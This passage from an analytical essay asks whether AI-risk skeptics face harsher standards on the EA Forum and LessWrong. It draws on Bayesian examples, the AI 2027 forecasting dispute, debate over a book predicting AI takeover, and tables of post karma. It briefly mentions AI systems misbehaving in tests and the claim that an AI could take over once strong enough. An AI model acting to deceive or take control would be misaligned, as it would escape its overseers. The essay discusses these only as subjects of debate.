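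Bensinger agreed with Soares's objection, but he thought "debunked" was too strong a word and that Sempere was right to resist if people around him were treating the matter as closed. Sempere remarked that nobody was working for a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". Bensinger replied with a public list he had written of reasons to worry less about AI. Sempere answered that he wasn't accusing anyone of hiding evidence. He argued that the community as a whole could be biased even if each member was honest, just as it took no conspiracy to produce a large number of medieval proofs of God.

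Bensinger and Sempere agreed that few people had done sustained, careful work on the skeptical side. Bensinger thought a reader could make up for this by finding the arguments and judging them directly, while Sempere thought vague arguments should count for less when most of the available arguments come from one side. Bensinger's warning about giving arguments less weight for this reason was a good one, because a reader who distrusts worried people for giving mostly reasons to worry, and also doubts their sincerity when they give as many reasons for hope, leaves them no way to be believed.

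### What uneven criticism does to the survivors

Suppose skeptics of AI risk and people worried about it each make 20 arguments, 10 sound and 10 flawed. Critics accept every sound argument, but they reject 8 of the 10 flawed skeptical arguments and only 4 of the 10 flawed arguments that AI is dangerous.

| | Skeptical arguments | Alarmed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Sound at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Flawed at the start | 10 | 10 |
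| Flawed ones that critics catch | 8 | 4 |
| Survivors | 12 | 16 |
| Sound survivors | 10 of 12 (83 percent) | 10 of 16 (63 percent) |

Uneven criticism makes the skeptical side look weaker to a reader who counts surviving arguments, 16 to 12 in favour of the alarmed side, even though both sides have the same number of sound arguments. That reader should still trust a surviving skeptical argument more than a surviving alarmed one, because it has passed a harder test.

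The second effect shrinks if the critics also reject sound arguments. If they mistakenly reject 3 of the 10 sound skeptical arguments and 1 of the 10 sound arguments for alarm, 9 skeptical arguments survive, of which 7 are sound, and 15 arguments for alarm survive, of which 9 are sound. The surviving skeptical arguments are still more likely to be sound, at 78 percent against 60, but readers have lost more sound arguments from the skeptical side.

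The shortage of writers that Sempere describes makes the count of surviving arguments even more misleading. If skeptics produce only 10 arguments, half of them flawed, and critics catch 4 of the 5 flawed ones, 6 survive, compared with 16 on the other side. Some of that gap comes from how many people were writing and some from how hard critics looked, and the reader can't tell from the count how much each contributed.

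Nobody has measured how often readers catch errors in alarmed arguments about AI risk compared with skeptical ones. Doing so would require planting known errors in both kinds of argument and counting how many of them readers find. Until then, readers can ask whether a motivated opponent has ever tried to refute each alarmed argument they find persuasive, instead of counting arguments.

### When a higher bar is fair

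It can be reasonable to demand more evidence for one conclusion than for another. Most people would believe a friend who said it rained in London, but would want photographs if the same friend said it rained frogs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much more evidence the less likely claim needs. In its simplest form, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

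A hypothetical reader, Carol, thinks there is a 90 percent chance that advanced AI is seriously dangerous and a 10 percent chance that it is safe, so her odds that it is safe are 1 to 9. She reads an essay concluding that AI is safe, by a careful author who gets questions like this right 75 percent of the time, whichever answer is right. Such an author is three times as likely to reach that conclusion if AI is safe as if it is dangerous, so Carol's odds triple to 3 to 9, a 25 percent chance that AI is safe. If the same author had concluded that AI was dangerous, Carol's confidence in danger would have risen from 90 to about 96 percent.

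Carol has treated the two possible essays identically but still doubts the skeptical one. She now thinks there is a 25 percent chance that AI is safe, so she must think there is a 75 percent chance that the author made a mistake somewhere. A skeptic who sees that the essay didn't convince her may wrongly feel that she applied a double standard.

She would be applying a higher standard if she also reasoned that the essay is probably wrong, so it can't be strong evidence, and cut its strength from 3 to 1.5. Her odds would then be 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent. But she believed the essay was probably wrong only because she started out at 90 percent, so she would be using that starting belief twice, once to set the odds and again to weaken the evidence.

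Carol can check herself by asking what score she would have given equally good reasoning for the opposite conclusion. If she would have given it a 3, this essay should also get a 3. She may still mark an essay down for a bad dataset or a missing step, as long as she would have looked just as hard for those flaws in an essay she agreed with.

The starting belief can also cause errors when skeptical arguments arrive one at a time. Three independent essays, each with a strength of 3, should together move Carol's odds that AI is safe from 1 to 9 (10 percent) up to 27 to 9 (75 percent). If she decides after each essay that it wasn't enough to change her mind, and returns to 10 percent before reading the next, her estimate will never change. Sempere had seen AI risk enthusiasts remark that every newcomer rejects the theory for a different reason, so newcomers can be won over only one by one. An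 advocate who answers each objection separately may never notice how much doubt the objections would justify together. The objections combine this way only if they are independent, so ten people repeating one mistake should count about once.

Carol can reasonably use her 90 percent to judge a new essay if it comes from her own study of the technical evidence. But if she took it from a community that had heard mostly one side, she is using the result of the earlier filtering as a reason to filter harder. One commenter on Sempere's essay described finding the arguments of very worried people persuasive, then correcting the resulting estimate down to about 5 percent because of concerns like Sempere's. Someone who has already made that correction shouldn't make it again whenever another skeptic mentions selection effects. Another commenter asked why the answer was 1 in 20 and not 1 in 1,000,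 and suspected that 5 percent had become a way of saying "can't rule it out".

Sometimes people openly defend a double standard. In a LessWrong thread, one user complained that comments critical of the rationalist community had to meet a much higher standard than favourable ones. Another agreed that there were two standards but said this was good, because a forum is friendlier when people can post praise without giving reasons but have to explain their dislike. That is a reasonable rule about manners, but if readers also apply it to claims of fact, someone who criticises a forecast will need far more evidence than someone who praises it.

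### The quarrel over AI 2027

In June 2025, Titotal wrote well over twenty pages about AI 2027, a scenario that came with statistical models of when AI would be able to do the work of the best programmers. One of the models extended a trend measured by METR, a research group that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take a human expert.

The main technical complaint concerned a version of the model in which each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and the infinite series adds up to 50 months. The curve therefore reaches tasks of unlimited length after 50 months, no matter how short the tasks AI can do today are. Titotal showed that even enormous changes to the starting point barely changed the forecast. Other complaints were that the curve fitted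 past data poorly, that there was too little evidence for choosing it, and that a graph the authors had publicised didn't match the model they had run.

Titotal's critique received a very good technical hearing. Titotal had discussed the work with the AI 2027 team before publishing. Eli Lifland, who led the timeline forecast, replied in detail, accepted several errors and revised the model, which moved the estimates somewhat later. He still thought modelling the question this way was worthwhile and that the broad forecast held up.

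Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read writer on AI who is very worried about the risk, praised the depth of titotal's critique and thanked titotal for it, but objected to the word "bad" in its title and to what he saw as an attempt to lower the standing of AI 2027. He also thought titotal had in places demanded too close a fit to past data, and that most other forecasts, including those of people who aren't worried about AI, would hold up less well under the same examination. If he is right, AI 2027 was held to a higher standard than its rivals, partly because it was published in enough detail for a critic to check.

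A commenter on Mowshowitz's article thought, by contrast, that Titotal was being held to the stricter standard. Titotal had posted a technical disagreement on two forums, while the AI 2027 team had presented its forecast as a gripping story and promoted it to an enormous audience. The commenter asked why the project could seek prestige this way if it was wrong for a critic to try to lower that prestige.

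Someone who had helped with AI 2027 denied any inconsistency. They said early drafts had gone through long technical discussion before the publicity. They wanted people to avoid rhetorical tricks, and thought titotal's post was much worse in that respect than AI 2027. The commenter accepted that someone could consistently dislike one and like the other, and attributed the difference to a disagreement about storytelling. The commenter distrusted emotionally gripping stories because they work equally well for true and false claims, while the other person valued them as a way to get people to engage. The commenter added that calling a model "bad" also gets people to engage.

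That last remark is hard to answer, because it is inconsistent to accept a vivid story for the sake of attention but object to a blunt title used for the same reason. But the double standard here, if there was one, concerned tone. The AI 2027 team did not ask titotal for more proof than it had asked of itself, and it changed its model in response.

The timing of the correction is more troubling, because a skeptic working unpaid found the problems with the curve two months after the scenario had reached a mass audience. The review before publication was extensive, yet the reviewers either missed the problems or didn't think they mattered. This is one case, but it is what one would expect if friendly reviewers catch fewer flaws than hostile ones. In the comments on fergusq's post, another user noted that the EA careers charity 80,000 Hours had spent $160,000 on a 34-minute video about AI 2027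 without mentioning that the forecast rested on its authors' subjective judgements.

### A demand for evidence

In *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, fergusq argues that forecasts of early AGI should meet the standard of evidence-based policy. In fergusq's view, researchers can publish results without peer review, but others should widely scrutinize and replicate those results before anyone bases large decisions on them. The post compares AI 2027's models to the budgets that politicians in fergusq's city draw up for railway projects. Supporters produce an optimistic budget and opponents a pessimistic one, and either side can justify any answer by adjusting assumptions about passengers and new jobs. Ordinary citizens can't spot how the spreadsheet has been manipulated, so fergusq advises them to distrust any model that lacks expert consensus.

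METR's measurements cover a limited range of tasks, mostly programming, where a computer can check the answer automatically. fergusq argued that rapid progress on these tasks is not evidence of progress on others. A commenter with experience in both academia and EA called METR's studies great first attempts, but saw barely any follow-up by other researchers and thought standards in EA were substantially worse than in academia. In an academic field, the commenter wrote, one surprising result prompts many attempts to reproduce it before anyone calls for drastic action.

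The main reply was that fergusq was applying a standard selectively. The commenter who argued this agreed that people predicting early AGI often exaggerate how reliable their methods are. But they said that peer-reviewed science also has failed replications and relies on stand-ins, such as animals for human patients, and nobody concludes that it contains no evidence. In their view, METR's data might be weak evidence rather than no evidence. They also objected to giving either side a burden of proof, because doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and it isn't based on evidence if good studies don't exist.

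fergusq replied that the alternative to spending on AI was spending on something with proven benefits, so the lack of good evidence did count against AI. The commenter answered with an example about shares. One will almost certainly return between 1 and 2 percent, and another somewhere between 0 and 10. The first is far more predictable, but most investors would expect more from the second.

A third participant tried to quantify the penalty for uncertainty. When people choose the option with the highest estimate, they tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance, so they should shrink uncertain estimates before comparing them. As a rule of thumb, the participant suggested that if one cause is 10 times as certain as another, the less certain one's estimate should be divided by 100, but cautioned that they might have misread the paper the rule came from.

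The figure of 100 is about right only when both estimates are very noisy compared with the real differences between causes. In the standard calculation, an estimate keeps V/(V + E) of its apparent advantage, where V is the variance in the true value of causes and E is the variance of the estimate's errors. Making the typical error 10 times larger makes E 100 times larger, and if V is small by comparison, the estimate's weight falls by nearly the same factor. But if V is 1, and E is 0.01 for one cause and 1 for the other, the weights are 0.99 and 0.5, a difference of only a factor of two. The selective-standard commenter accepted that uncertain estimates should be shrunk, and argued only that AI might still come out ahead afterwards. That seems right, so the two sides have to argue about the sizes of V and E, which neither tried to estimate.

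fergusq's own claims don't all meet the standard either. They wrote that most AI interventions aren't tractable and might even do harm, and compared building a god-like AI to turning lead into gold, without citing replicated studies for either. A defender could say that the person asking for money should carry the burden. That's a fair rule for deciding what to fund, but "AI interventions probably don't work" is a factual claim, and it needs as much support as the claim that they do.

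The debate also illustrates a problem that another Forum user described a few weeks later. *Don't accuse your interlocutor of making arguments that aren't rooted in evidence* (TFD, 2026) argues that this charge is too vague to be useful. It might mean that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, that the theory is wrong, or that the other person gave no reason at all, which is rare. The discussion then turns to what counts as evidence and never returns to the subject. TFD advised people to say which part is wrong. fergusq and the selective-standard commenter had spent most of their exchange on the meaning of "evidence" and hardly discussed whether METR's trend would hold outside programming.

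### Theories that fit every result

The founders of Mechanize, a company whose founding was controversial in EA because it aims to automate work with AI, made a harsher version of the complaint in "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", their review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They objected that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies instead of evidence, and argued that the theory makes no prediction that could prove it wrong before the catastrophe. They said believers count bad behaviour by today's AI systems as confirmation but respond to good behaviour by saying that more powerful systems will be different. The founders took the mostly cooperative behaviour of current systems as evidence that training can give an AI acceptable values.

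Bayes' rule also requires believers who would become more worried if AI systems misbehaved in a test to become less worried if the systems behaved well. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real, and that the systems would misbehave with 90 percent probability if it is and 60 percent if it isn't. Misbehaviour should raise their estimate of the danger to about 27 percent, and good behaviour should lower it to about 6 percent. Believers who treat both results as bad news make the error that Mechanize describes, and so do skeptics who treat misbehaviour as a harmless bug and good behaviour as reassurance.

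The main rebuttal is that a theory can be right even if it is hard to test early. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to track each molecule. They also argue that nobody can see whether an AI would take over until it is strong enough to do so, and by then a failed test can't be repeated. If so, good behaviour from weaker systems is only weak evidence of safety, though it is still some evidence. The argument is also not a positive reason to expect disaster, which has to come from elsewhere in the book.

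A second rebuttal is that the prediction "it will be fine" is equally hard to test in advance. Mechanize's founders have to extrapolate from today's systems to much more powerful ones, just as the book does, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. That interest and an author's long public commitment to the opposite conclusion are both reasons to check the reasoning carefully. A third rebuttal is that many people who worry about AI don't accept the book's near-certainty. Refuting it doesn't rule out a 5 or 10 percent chance of disaster, which would still be alarming.

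Critics of the book who are themselves worried about AI faced a different problem, that of being treated as complacent. MacAskill published a short, negative review in which he also called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger responded as though MacAskill thought the situation was basically under control. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Bensinger this was a straw man. As Shlegeris understood it, MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5 percent, considered that risk far too high, and thought the AI companies were reckless.

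Shlegeris thought that people at MIRI often mistook the claim that an argument for disaster overlooks some consideration for the claim that the consideration guarantees safety. The critic then has to defend a much stronger claim than the one they made. This holds the critic to a higher standard of proof, because a person can show that an argument is flawed without proving the opposite conclusion.

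Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident. He had read "enormously important" as possibly just a polite way of describing a 1 in 10,000 chance, and as a signal that MacAskill wasn't on the side of the complete skeptics. But he also said that MacAskill had misrepresented MIRI in a dozen ways, and found it funny how little anyone seemed to care. Shlegeris didn't accept Bensinger's overall view of the review. He replied that the book deliberately centres on a claim of near-certain extinction, so reviewers could fairly test that claim and not the weaker ones around it. This is a good reason for a higher bar, whichever side the author is on. Someone who says disaster is 95 percent likely has to rule out far more than someone who says 5 percent, and so does a skeptic who says it is one in a million.

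### What AI progress has tested

Some skeptics predicted that AI would not become very capable soon, and others that very capable AI would not cause a catastrophe. AI progress has provided much more evidence about the first prediction than the second, but an estimate of doom depends on both. Sempere thought there was about a 40 percent chance that people would be able to build advanced, power-seeking AI by 2070, and about a 10 percent chance of doom. Assuming doom requires such an AI, his estimates imply about a 25 percent chance of doom if people can build it. If rapid progress then raised the 40 percent to 90 percent but gave him no reason to change the 25 percent, his estimate of doom should rise from 10 to 22.5 percent.

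If a skeptic put the chance of doom given capable AI at 0.1 percent, evidence of AI progress alone could not raise their overall estimate of doom above 0.1 percent, even if it made capable AI certain. Readers who become more dismissive of this skeptic because AI turned out to be good at programming or mathematics are punishing them for predicting otherwise, which they may never have done.

Doubts about what AI can do have held up badly, so a fair reader should now expect stronger evidence from anyone who repeats them. In 2026, an AI-generated paper on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős impressed Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians. He thought it revealed a closer connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had previously made explicit, and that this connection mattered well beyond the problem itself. The claim that language models could only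 repeat what people had already written was wrong about research mathematics.

Some other doubts about capability remain. fergusq had attributed the rapid progress in programming to computers being able to check the answers. Computers can largely check answers in mathematics too, so fergusq's explanation would predict success there. That success does count against the claim that progress in programming is no evidence about any other field. A better test would be work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, such as running a company or designing a policy.

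The same events can be used to check forecasts by people worried about AI risk. In his exchange with Sempere, Bensinger expected AGI to come from relatively new methods and sudden jumps in ability, not just from giving more computing power and data to GPT-style models, the kind behind ChatGPT. He gave those jumps as a reason why understanding earlier systems might not help people control later ones. If gradual improvements to familiar methods are enough to reach AGI, he will have been wrong about something that mattered to his argument. Readers who trust skeptics less because of failed forecasts about AI's abilities should then apply the same standard to him.

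## How Forum voters have scored skeptical posts

Many people who followed the arguments over AI 2027 and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* never commented, so their votes are the only public sign of what they thought. The EA Forum now has enough skeptical posts to compare their karma with that of other AI posts.

### What goes into a score

On the EA Forum, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth 1 point from a brand-new user, 3 from a user with 100 karma, 6 at 1,000 and 9 at 10,000. The maximum of 16 requires 500,000 karma, and a commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* noted that nobody at the time had even 25,000. But a fairly heavy vote is easy to earn. In *Revisiting the karma system*, Arepo (2022) reported having a strong vote worth 5 points, and nearly 6, after writing fewer than a dozen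 posts.

Arepo worried that this system encourages groupthink. Henry Howard, who started the *Poll* on vote weights, described how that could happen: people who express popular views earn karma, which gives their votes more weight, and they then use those votes to upvote the same views.

Weighting votes by karma puts skeptics at a small further disadvantage, but it hurts them far less than being outnumbered does. Suppose 67 users worry about AI and 33 are skeptics, and everyone strongly upvotes only their own side. If all votes count equally, posts from the worried side outscore skeptical ones by about 2.0 to 1. If the majority's success leaves its members with 10,000 karma each while the skeptics have 5,000, their strong votes are worth 9 points and 8 points respectively, and the ratio rises to about 2.3 to 1.

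Heavy votes matter most when few people have voted. If a new post has one upvote from a new user, a strong downvote from someone with 5,000 karma lowers its score from 1 to −7. A commenter on Arepo's post objected that this lets one person anonymously hide a post from the front page. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that it rarely matters there, because many active voters browse a list of all posts, where a negative score attracts slightly more attention than a low positive one. The commenter, a frequent user of the EA Forum, hadn't known such a list existed.

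A net score also doesn't show how divided the voters were. Jason, a commenter in the *Poll* discussion, described two ways an item could score −6. In one, three people cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points, and nine people, three quarters of the voters, cast ordinary upvotes worth 2 points each. In the other, five people cast strong downvotes and four cast strong upvotes, each worth 6 points.

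The Forum also shows how many votes an item has received. For a long time, this number included people who had only clicked "agree" or "disagree", so a comment could show three votes and 1 point. Cheng (2025), who ran the Forum's team, wrote in *EA Forum update (June 2025)* that this had led people to overestimate how much others had downvoted them. Her team fixed the count that year. Some authors who complained of downvotes before then may have misread the display.

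### The tagged posts and a baseline

In September 2026 the EA Forum's *AI risk skepticism* page listed 186 posts. Their median score was 31. Twenty-three scored more than 100 points, and six scored below zero. The top four were by Sempere (442), Trötzmüller (293), Grace (287) and titotal (286).

Users apply the tag loosely. About 40 of the posts defend the case for AI risk or are about something else, such as a tool for exploring the Forum's tags. "The AI people have been right a lot", by the journalist Dylan Matthews, is one of these and has 180 points. The remaining 146 posts have a median score of 35. Another reader would sort some borderline titles differently, but that changes the median by only about a point.

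The EA Forum's *AI safety* page provides a baseline. The first 145 posts it listed in September 2026 date from 2021 to 2026.

| Score | Skeptical posts | AI safety posts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 to 9 | 20 | 17 |
| 10 to 29 | 42 | 44 |
| 30 to 100 | 62 | 62 |
| Over 100 | 18 | 20 |
| **Total** | **146** | **145** |
| **Median** | **35** | **35** |

The two columns are nearly identical, so Forum voters probably don't punish skepticism heavily in general. They could still be punishing it moderately. Scores vary widely (the middle half of the skeptical posts runs from 14 to 63), so a comparison of this size would reliably detect only a penalty of roughly 30 percent or more.

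The baseline is also too easy to match. The AI safety posts include many notices that were unlikely to score well, such as the announcement of a new group in Bulgaria (16 points) and a call for applications to a course in India (23). So although a typical skeptical essay scores about as well as a typical AI safety post, it might score worse than an equally careful essay arguing that AI is dangerous. The page sorts posts by relevance, so the first 145 aren't a random sample, and five posts appear in both columns. Both columns may also be missing some low scores, because authors can delete posts that did badly and users may not tag posts that were ignored.

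### Karma inflation and deflation

Scores from different years aren't comparable either. Until late 2018, every vote counted for one point. The Forum then introduced weighted votes without recalculating the old ones, and average scores rose as the site grew. Activity peaked in November 2022, when FTX collapsed, and monthly users fell by about a third over the next two years. Cheng reported that usage declined throughout 2024 and was stable in the first months of 2025. According to *Moving on from the EA Forum*, the team prevented a further decline in 2025.

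Median scores have fallen along with readership. The table gives the number of posts in brackets and leaves out the AI safety median for 2022, because the list has only three posts from that year.

| Year | Skeptical posts | AI safety posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 59 (22) | – |
| 2023 | 50.5 (22) | 54.5 (52) |
| 2024 | 47 (19) | 25.5 (60) |
| 2025 | 29 (45) | 23.5 (16) |
| 2026 | 16 (25) | 16.5 (12) |

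The median skeptical post scored 59 in 2022 and 16 in 2026. The median for AI safety posts fell about as far between 2023 and 2026, and the two medians for 2026 are practically equal, so the decline alone doesn't show that voters lost patience with skeptics as AI improved. Skeptical posts scored much higher than AI safety posts in 2024, though the many notices among that year's AI safety posts probably explain much of the gap.

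The decline probably has little to do with recent posts having had less time to collect votes, because most posts stop gaining karma quickly. In a copy of the EA Forum's *AI safety* page from late December 2024, Hyvärinen's post had 213 points and a skeptical essay by Nora Belrose had 84. Neither score had changed 21 months later. However, a post about donations that was a month old in the December copy rose from 160 to 181.

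Relative to the median skeptical post of its year, titotal's critique of AI 2027 scored highest, at about ten times the median, and Sempere's essay came next at about nine times. Sempere also published at a favorable time. *EA EDA* (2024), an analysis of the Forum's 2023 data, describes January and February 2023 as very unusual because people were crowding onto the site to discuss FTX and several other scandals.

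### The posts at the bottom

Six posts on the skepticism page have scores below zero, and four of them are skeptical of AI risk: Toni Muendel's "AGI Isn't Close" (−8), Roko's "The Dissolution of AI Safety" (−7), Julian Nalenz's argument that misaligned AGI won't lead to mass killings (−3) and one of Oscar Davies's short posts against AI 2027 (−2). The lowest-scoring post (−17) is about animal rights and neoliberalism, not AI risk, and the remaining one warns of dangers from interacting AI systems.

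A single strong vote can be worth 8 or 9 points, so any of these scores could have come from two or three people or from dozens of evenly divided voters. Muendel's post has 24 comments, so plenty of people noticed it.

Nalenz had also posted "The 'low-hanging fruits' of AI safety" seven weeks earlier, and it ended on −1 even though its conclusion wasn't skeptical. Little-known writers who warn about AI also score poorly. Ihor Ivliev posted three warnings in the summer of 2025, and they have 3, 1 and 0 points. When a newcomer's skeptical essay gets 2 points, the reason may therefore be that the Forum gives most unfamiliar writers low scores.

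### What the same authors scored elsewhere

Titotal's June 2026 post, which asks whether the top estimates of existential risk are 50,000 times too high, scored 58. That is typical for titotal, whose 13 posts under the tag have a median score of 59, and more than three times the median for skeptical posts that year. Two of titotal's posts scored far higher. The June 2025 critique of AI 2027, the most talked-about forecast of the year, scored 286. A 2024 post on why criticism of EA is so often hostile and lazy, a subject on which any regular Forum reader could have an opinion, scored 219. Titotal's essay on whether many specialised AIs could add up to an AGI scored only 31.

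James Fodor's skeptical posts go back further, to his 2018 critique of *Superintelligence*, no part of which scored above 22 points. His May 2020 review of the AI and pandemic chapters of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, scored 111. His critique of AI takeover scenarios scored 53 in 2022, "Why I am Still Skeptical about AGI by 2030" scored 134 in May 2025, and "Against Credulous AI Hype" scored 51 in April 2026.

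The rise after 2018 is weak evidence about attitudes to skeptics, because the site was growing and had only just changed how it counted votes. Two skeptical posts that Fodor wrote in 2025 for roughly the same readers make a more useful comparison. In February, ten weeks before his 134-point post, he published an essay arguing that benchmark scores are a poor measure of how well AI systems reason. It has 12 points. It is also longer, taking 24 minutes to read compared with six for the 134-point post.

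Grace is one of the few authors with posts on both sides. Her counterarguments to the case for AI risk earned 287 points in October 2022. Ten weeks later another user posted a link to her essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", and that post got 84. Her August 2024 post "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk" got 30. If voters simply rewarded alarm, the first post should have scored lower than the other two.

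The two posts' scores are hard to compare. The counterarguments take 34 minutes to read and are much more thorough than the list of ten arguments, which also came out when the Forum was less active. Voters may also have given Grace credit for fairness because she set out objections to a concern she shares, and they might not give a committed skeptic the same credit for the same objections.

Vasco Grilo posted 21 of the 186 tagged items, mostly links to other people's essays, with scores from 9 to 202 and a median of 29. Grilo is one of the best-known people on the Forum. When Brooks ranked authors by how much attention their posts drew from commenters in 2024 and 2025, Grilo's score was almost nine times that of the author in 37th place. Grilo's most popular item was the €10,000 bet against extinction, followed by the link to Mechanize's attack on Yudkowsky and Soares. But a familiar name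 doesn't guarantee a high score, as Grilo's link to an argument that AGI won't make labour worthless got 9 points.

### One text, two forums

Some authors published the same text on the EA Forum and LessWrong, so the author, the argument and usually the date are the same on both sites. The sites also use the same vote weights. The table compares EA Forum scores with those on LessWrong's *AI Risk Skepticism* page.

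| Post | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, counterarguments (2022) | 287 | 375 |
| Quintin Pope, objections to Yudkowsky (2023) | 166 | 363 |
| Pope, evolution and the "sharp left turn" (2023) | 43 | 214 |
| Belrose, counting arguments (2024) | 84 | 111 |
| DavidW, deceptive alignment (2023) | 54 | 89 |
| titotal, case against AI doom (2023) | 76 | 90 |
| cdkg, language agents (2023) | 29 | 39 |
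| Trazzi, interview with Blake Richards (2022) | 63 | 41 |
| Question about AI safety pitches (2022) | 70 | 28 |
| Belrose, video on Bostrom's argument (2024) | 31 | 16 |
| titotal, fanatical maximisers (2023) | 43 | 5 |

Pope's post on the "sharp left turn" earned five times as many points on LessWrong as on the EA Forum, the largest ratio among the texts that did better on LessWrong. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly leap ahead while its good behaviour fails to keep up. People who expect this often cite human evolution as a precedent, but Pope argued that evolution provides no evidence for it.

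A more likely explanation for that gap than hostility to skeptics is that LessWrong has more readers who enjoy detailed arguments about how AI systems learn. Pope's post has 65 comments there and two on the EA Forum. If hostility were the cause, LessWrong voters should have been harsher, since Yudkowsky founded the site and it attracts many of the people with the highest estimates of AI risk.

Pope's 43 was not an especially low score for the EA Forum. On the same day, Bensinger posted there about disagreements over existential risk within machine learning and got 61. Six days later, Soares posted "But why would the AI kill us?" and got 45, which was not meaningfully higher than Pope's score. Both Bensinger and Soares had worked to persuade people that AI is extremely dangerous. Three posts can't establish a rule, but they are close to the comparison needed to test the complaint, since they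 appeared within a week on related subjects.

The other rows are a reason not to read too much into any single gap. Seven of the 11 texts did better on LessWrong and four did better on the EA Forum. In May 2023, LessWrong users gave titotal's post on fanatical maximisers 5 points, and less than two weeks later they gave titotal's broader case against AI doom 90 points. The table also lacks a control group of essays that are alarmed about AI risk. If those essays typically score twice as high on LessWrong as on the EA Forum, a skeptical essay that scores only a third higher there, like Grace's, has done relatively badly. Anyone could check this by collecting the scores of alarmed essays that appeared on both sites.

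### Doubt from insiders and denial from newcomers

The highest and lowest scores suggest a narrower complaint, that voters welcome doubts about extreme estimates from a known insider but dislike flat denial from a stranger. Sempere, a forecaster who put the chance of doom at about 10 percent, has the top score. Lifland, later of the AI 2027 team, got 216 in 2022 for explaining why he hesitated to accept high estimates of near-term risk. Hyvärinen, who hadn't made up her mind, got 213. Muendel, who said that AGI isn't close, has the lowest score.

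These examples differ both in how well readers know the author and in how strongly the author denies the risk. The table separates these factors, using titles and visible posting history as rough guides.

| | Doubts or low estimates | Flat denial |
|---|---|---|
| Established author | Sempere 442, Lifland 216 | Bouchard 46, 24 and 8 |
| Newcomer or little-known author | Liam Robins 55, Tarar 30 | cveres 13, squek 8, Muendel −8 |

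Scores fall from left to right and from top to bottom, even after adjusting for the year. Yarrow Bouchard wrote in three posts that there will be no AGI on 1 January 2030, that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely, and that AI won't reach general intelligence by scaling up. The posts drew 54, 44 and 31 comments, and each got more comments than points, so readers were engaged but not very approving. Robins, who put the chance of doom at 2.76 percent, got 55 points and 11 comments.

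The examples are few and chosen by hand, and others don't fit the pattern. The economist Eli Dourado is an outsider who doubted that AI would soon transform the economy, but another user's link to his essay "Heretical Thoughts on AI" has 142 points. Roko, who is familiar to rationalists, got −7. Robins may also have argued better than Muendel, which readers can't judge from titles and scores.

The lower scores for newcomers don't seem specific to skeptics, given how Ivliev's warnings scored. Voters also gave flat denial lower scores, and they may treat certainty of doom similarly. Greg Colbourn, who took the other side of Grilo's bet, posted in October 2023 that a global stop to advanced AI was "our only reasonable hope". His post got 79 points and 83 comments. Five months earlier, Joe Carlsmith's more measured essay on how people should revise their beliefs about AI risk had earned 135 points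 and 12 comments. These scores fit Bensinger's claim that the most comfortable position in EA was to take AI risk seriously, but less seriously than MIRI did. If he was right, a skeptic who puts the risk near zero would be about as uncomfortable as someone nearly certain of doom.

Voters have rewarded harsh criticism that assumes AI is dangerous. An anonymous critique of Redwood Research has 338 points on the older EA Forum list. Gideon Futerman has 239 for a post arguing that "Situational Awareness", a widely read essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, undermines safety. He had also posted links to two talks, one of them by Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who is scathing about EA, and that post has −7 points. It was only a minute long, so the low score may reflect voters' views of brief link posts more than their views of Gebru.

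*EA EDA* found that criticism also scored well across the whole Forum in 2023. Among topics with at least 20 posts, criticism of EA organisations ranked second by average karma, criticism of EA culture third and criticism of work in EA fifth. AI safety wasn't in the top ten. Titotal was among the ten users with the most karma that year, despite openly criticising many of the movement's causes and arguments. But *EA EDA* notes that a high average reflects how much attention a topic gets more than how well people receive it. Posts about the community interest nearly everyone, so more people vote on them, and most votes are upvotes. A skeptic who writes about how EA members reason therefore has a larger potential audience than one who writes about neural networks.

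### What would settle it

No published study has isolated the effect of a skeptical stance on karma. The closest work is by Brooks and two colleagues at a Future of Life Foundation fellowship, who collected every Forum post and comment from 2024 and most of 2025. One of them, Alejandro Botas, had AI models grade every fourth post from 1 to 10 on criteria such as reasoning, use of evidence, controversy and the author's fame. The models didn't assess whether a post was skeptical about AI risk. One monthly summary, also written with AI, described titotal's critique of AI 2027 as "devastatingly popular".

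Botas's quality grades would be risky to use in a test for bias. He checked them partly by how closely they matched karma, and took a closer match as a sign of a better grader, though he acknowledged that karma is a flawed measure of quality. If voters took 20 points off every skeptical essay, a grader chosen for its agreement with voters might also mark skeptical essays down. If it did, researchers comparing essays with equal grades would find little or no penalty, because the grades would already include it.

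The raw material for a better study is easy to get. Brooks offered to share the team's data and code, an earlier dataset called *(Cleaned) EA Forum data for your interest and enjoyment* covers posts up to May 2022, and the Forum lets anyone download posts, scores and vote counts. The hard part is judging stance and quality fairly. Researchers could remove names and scores from every post that argues about AI risk, then ask raters from both camps to mark how skeptical each one is and how well it argues. They could then estimate:

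log(score + 20) = month + length + topic + author's karma + quality + *b* × skeptical + *c* × skeptical × newcomer

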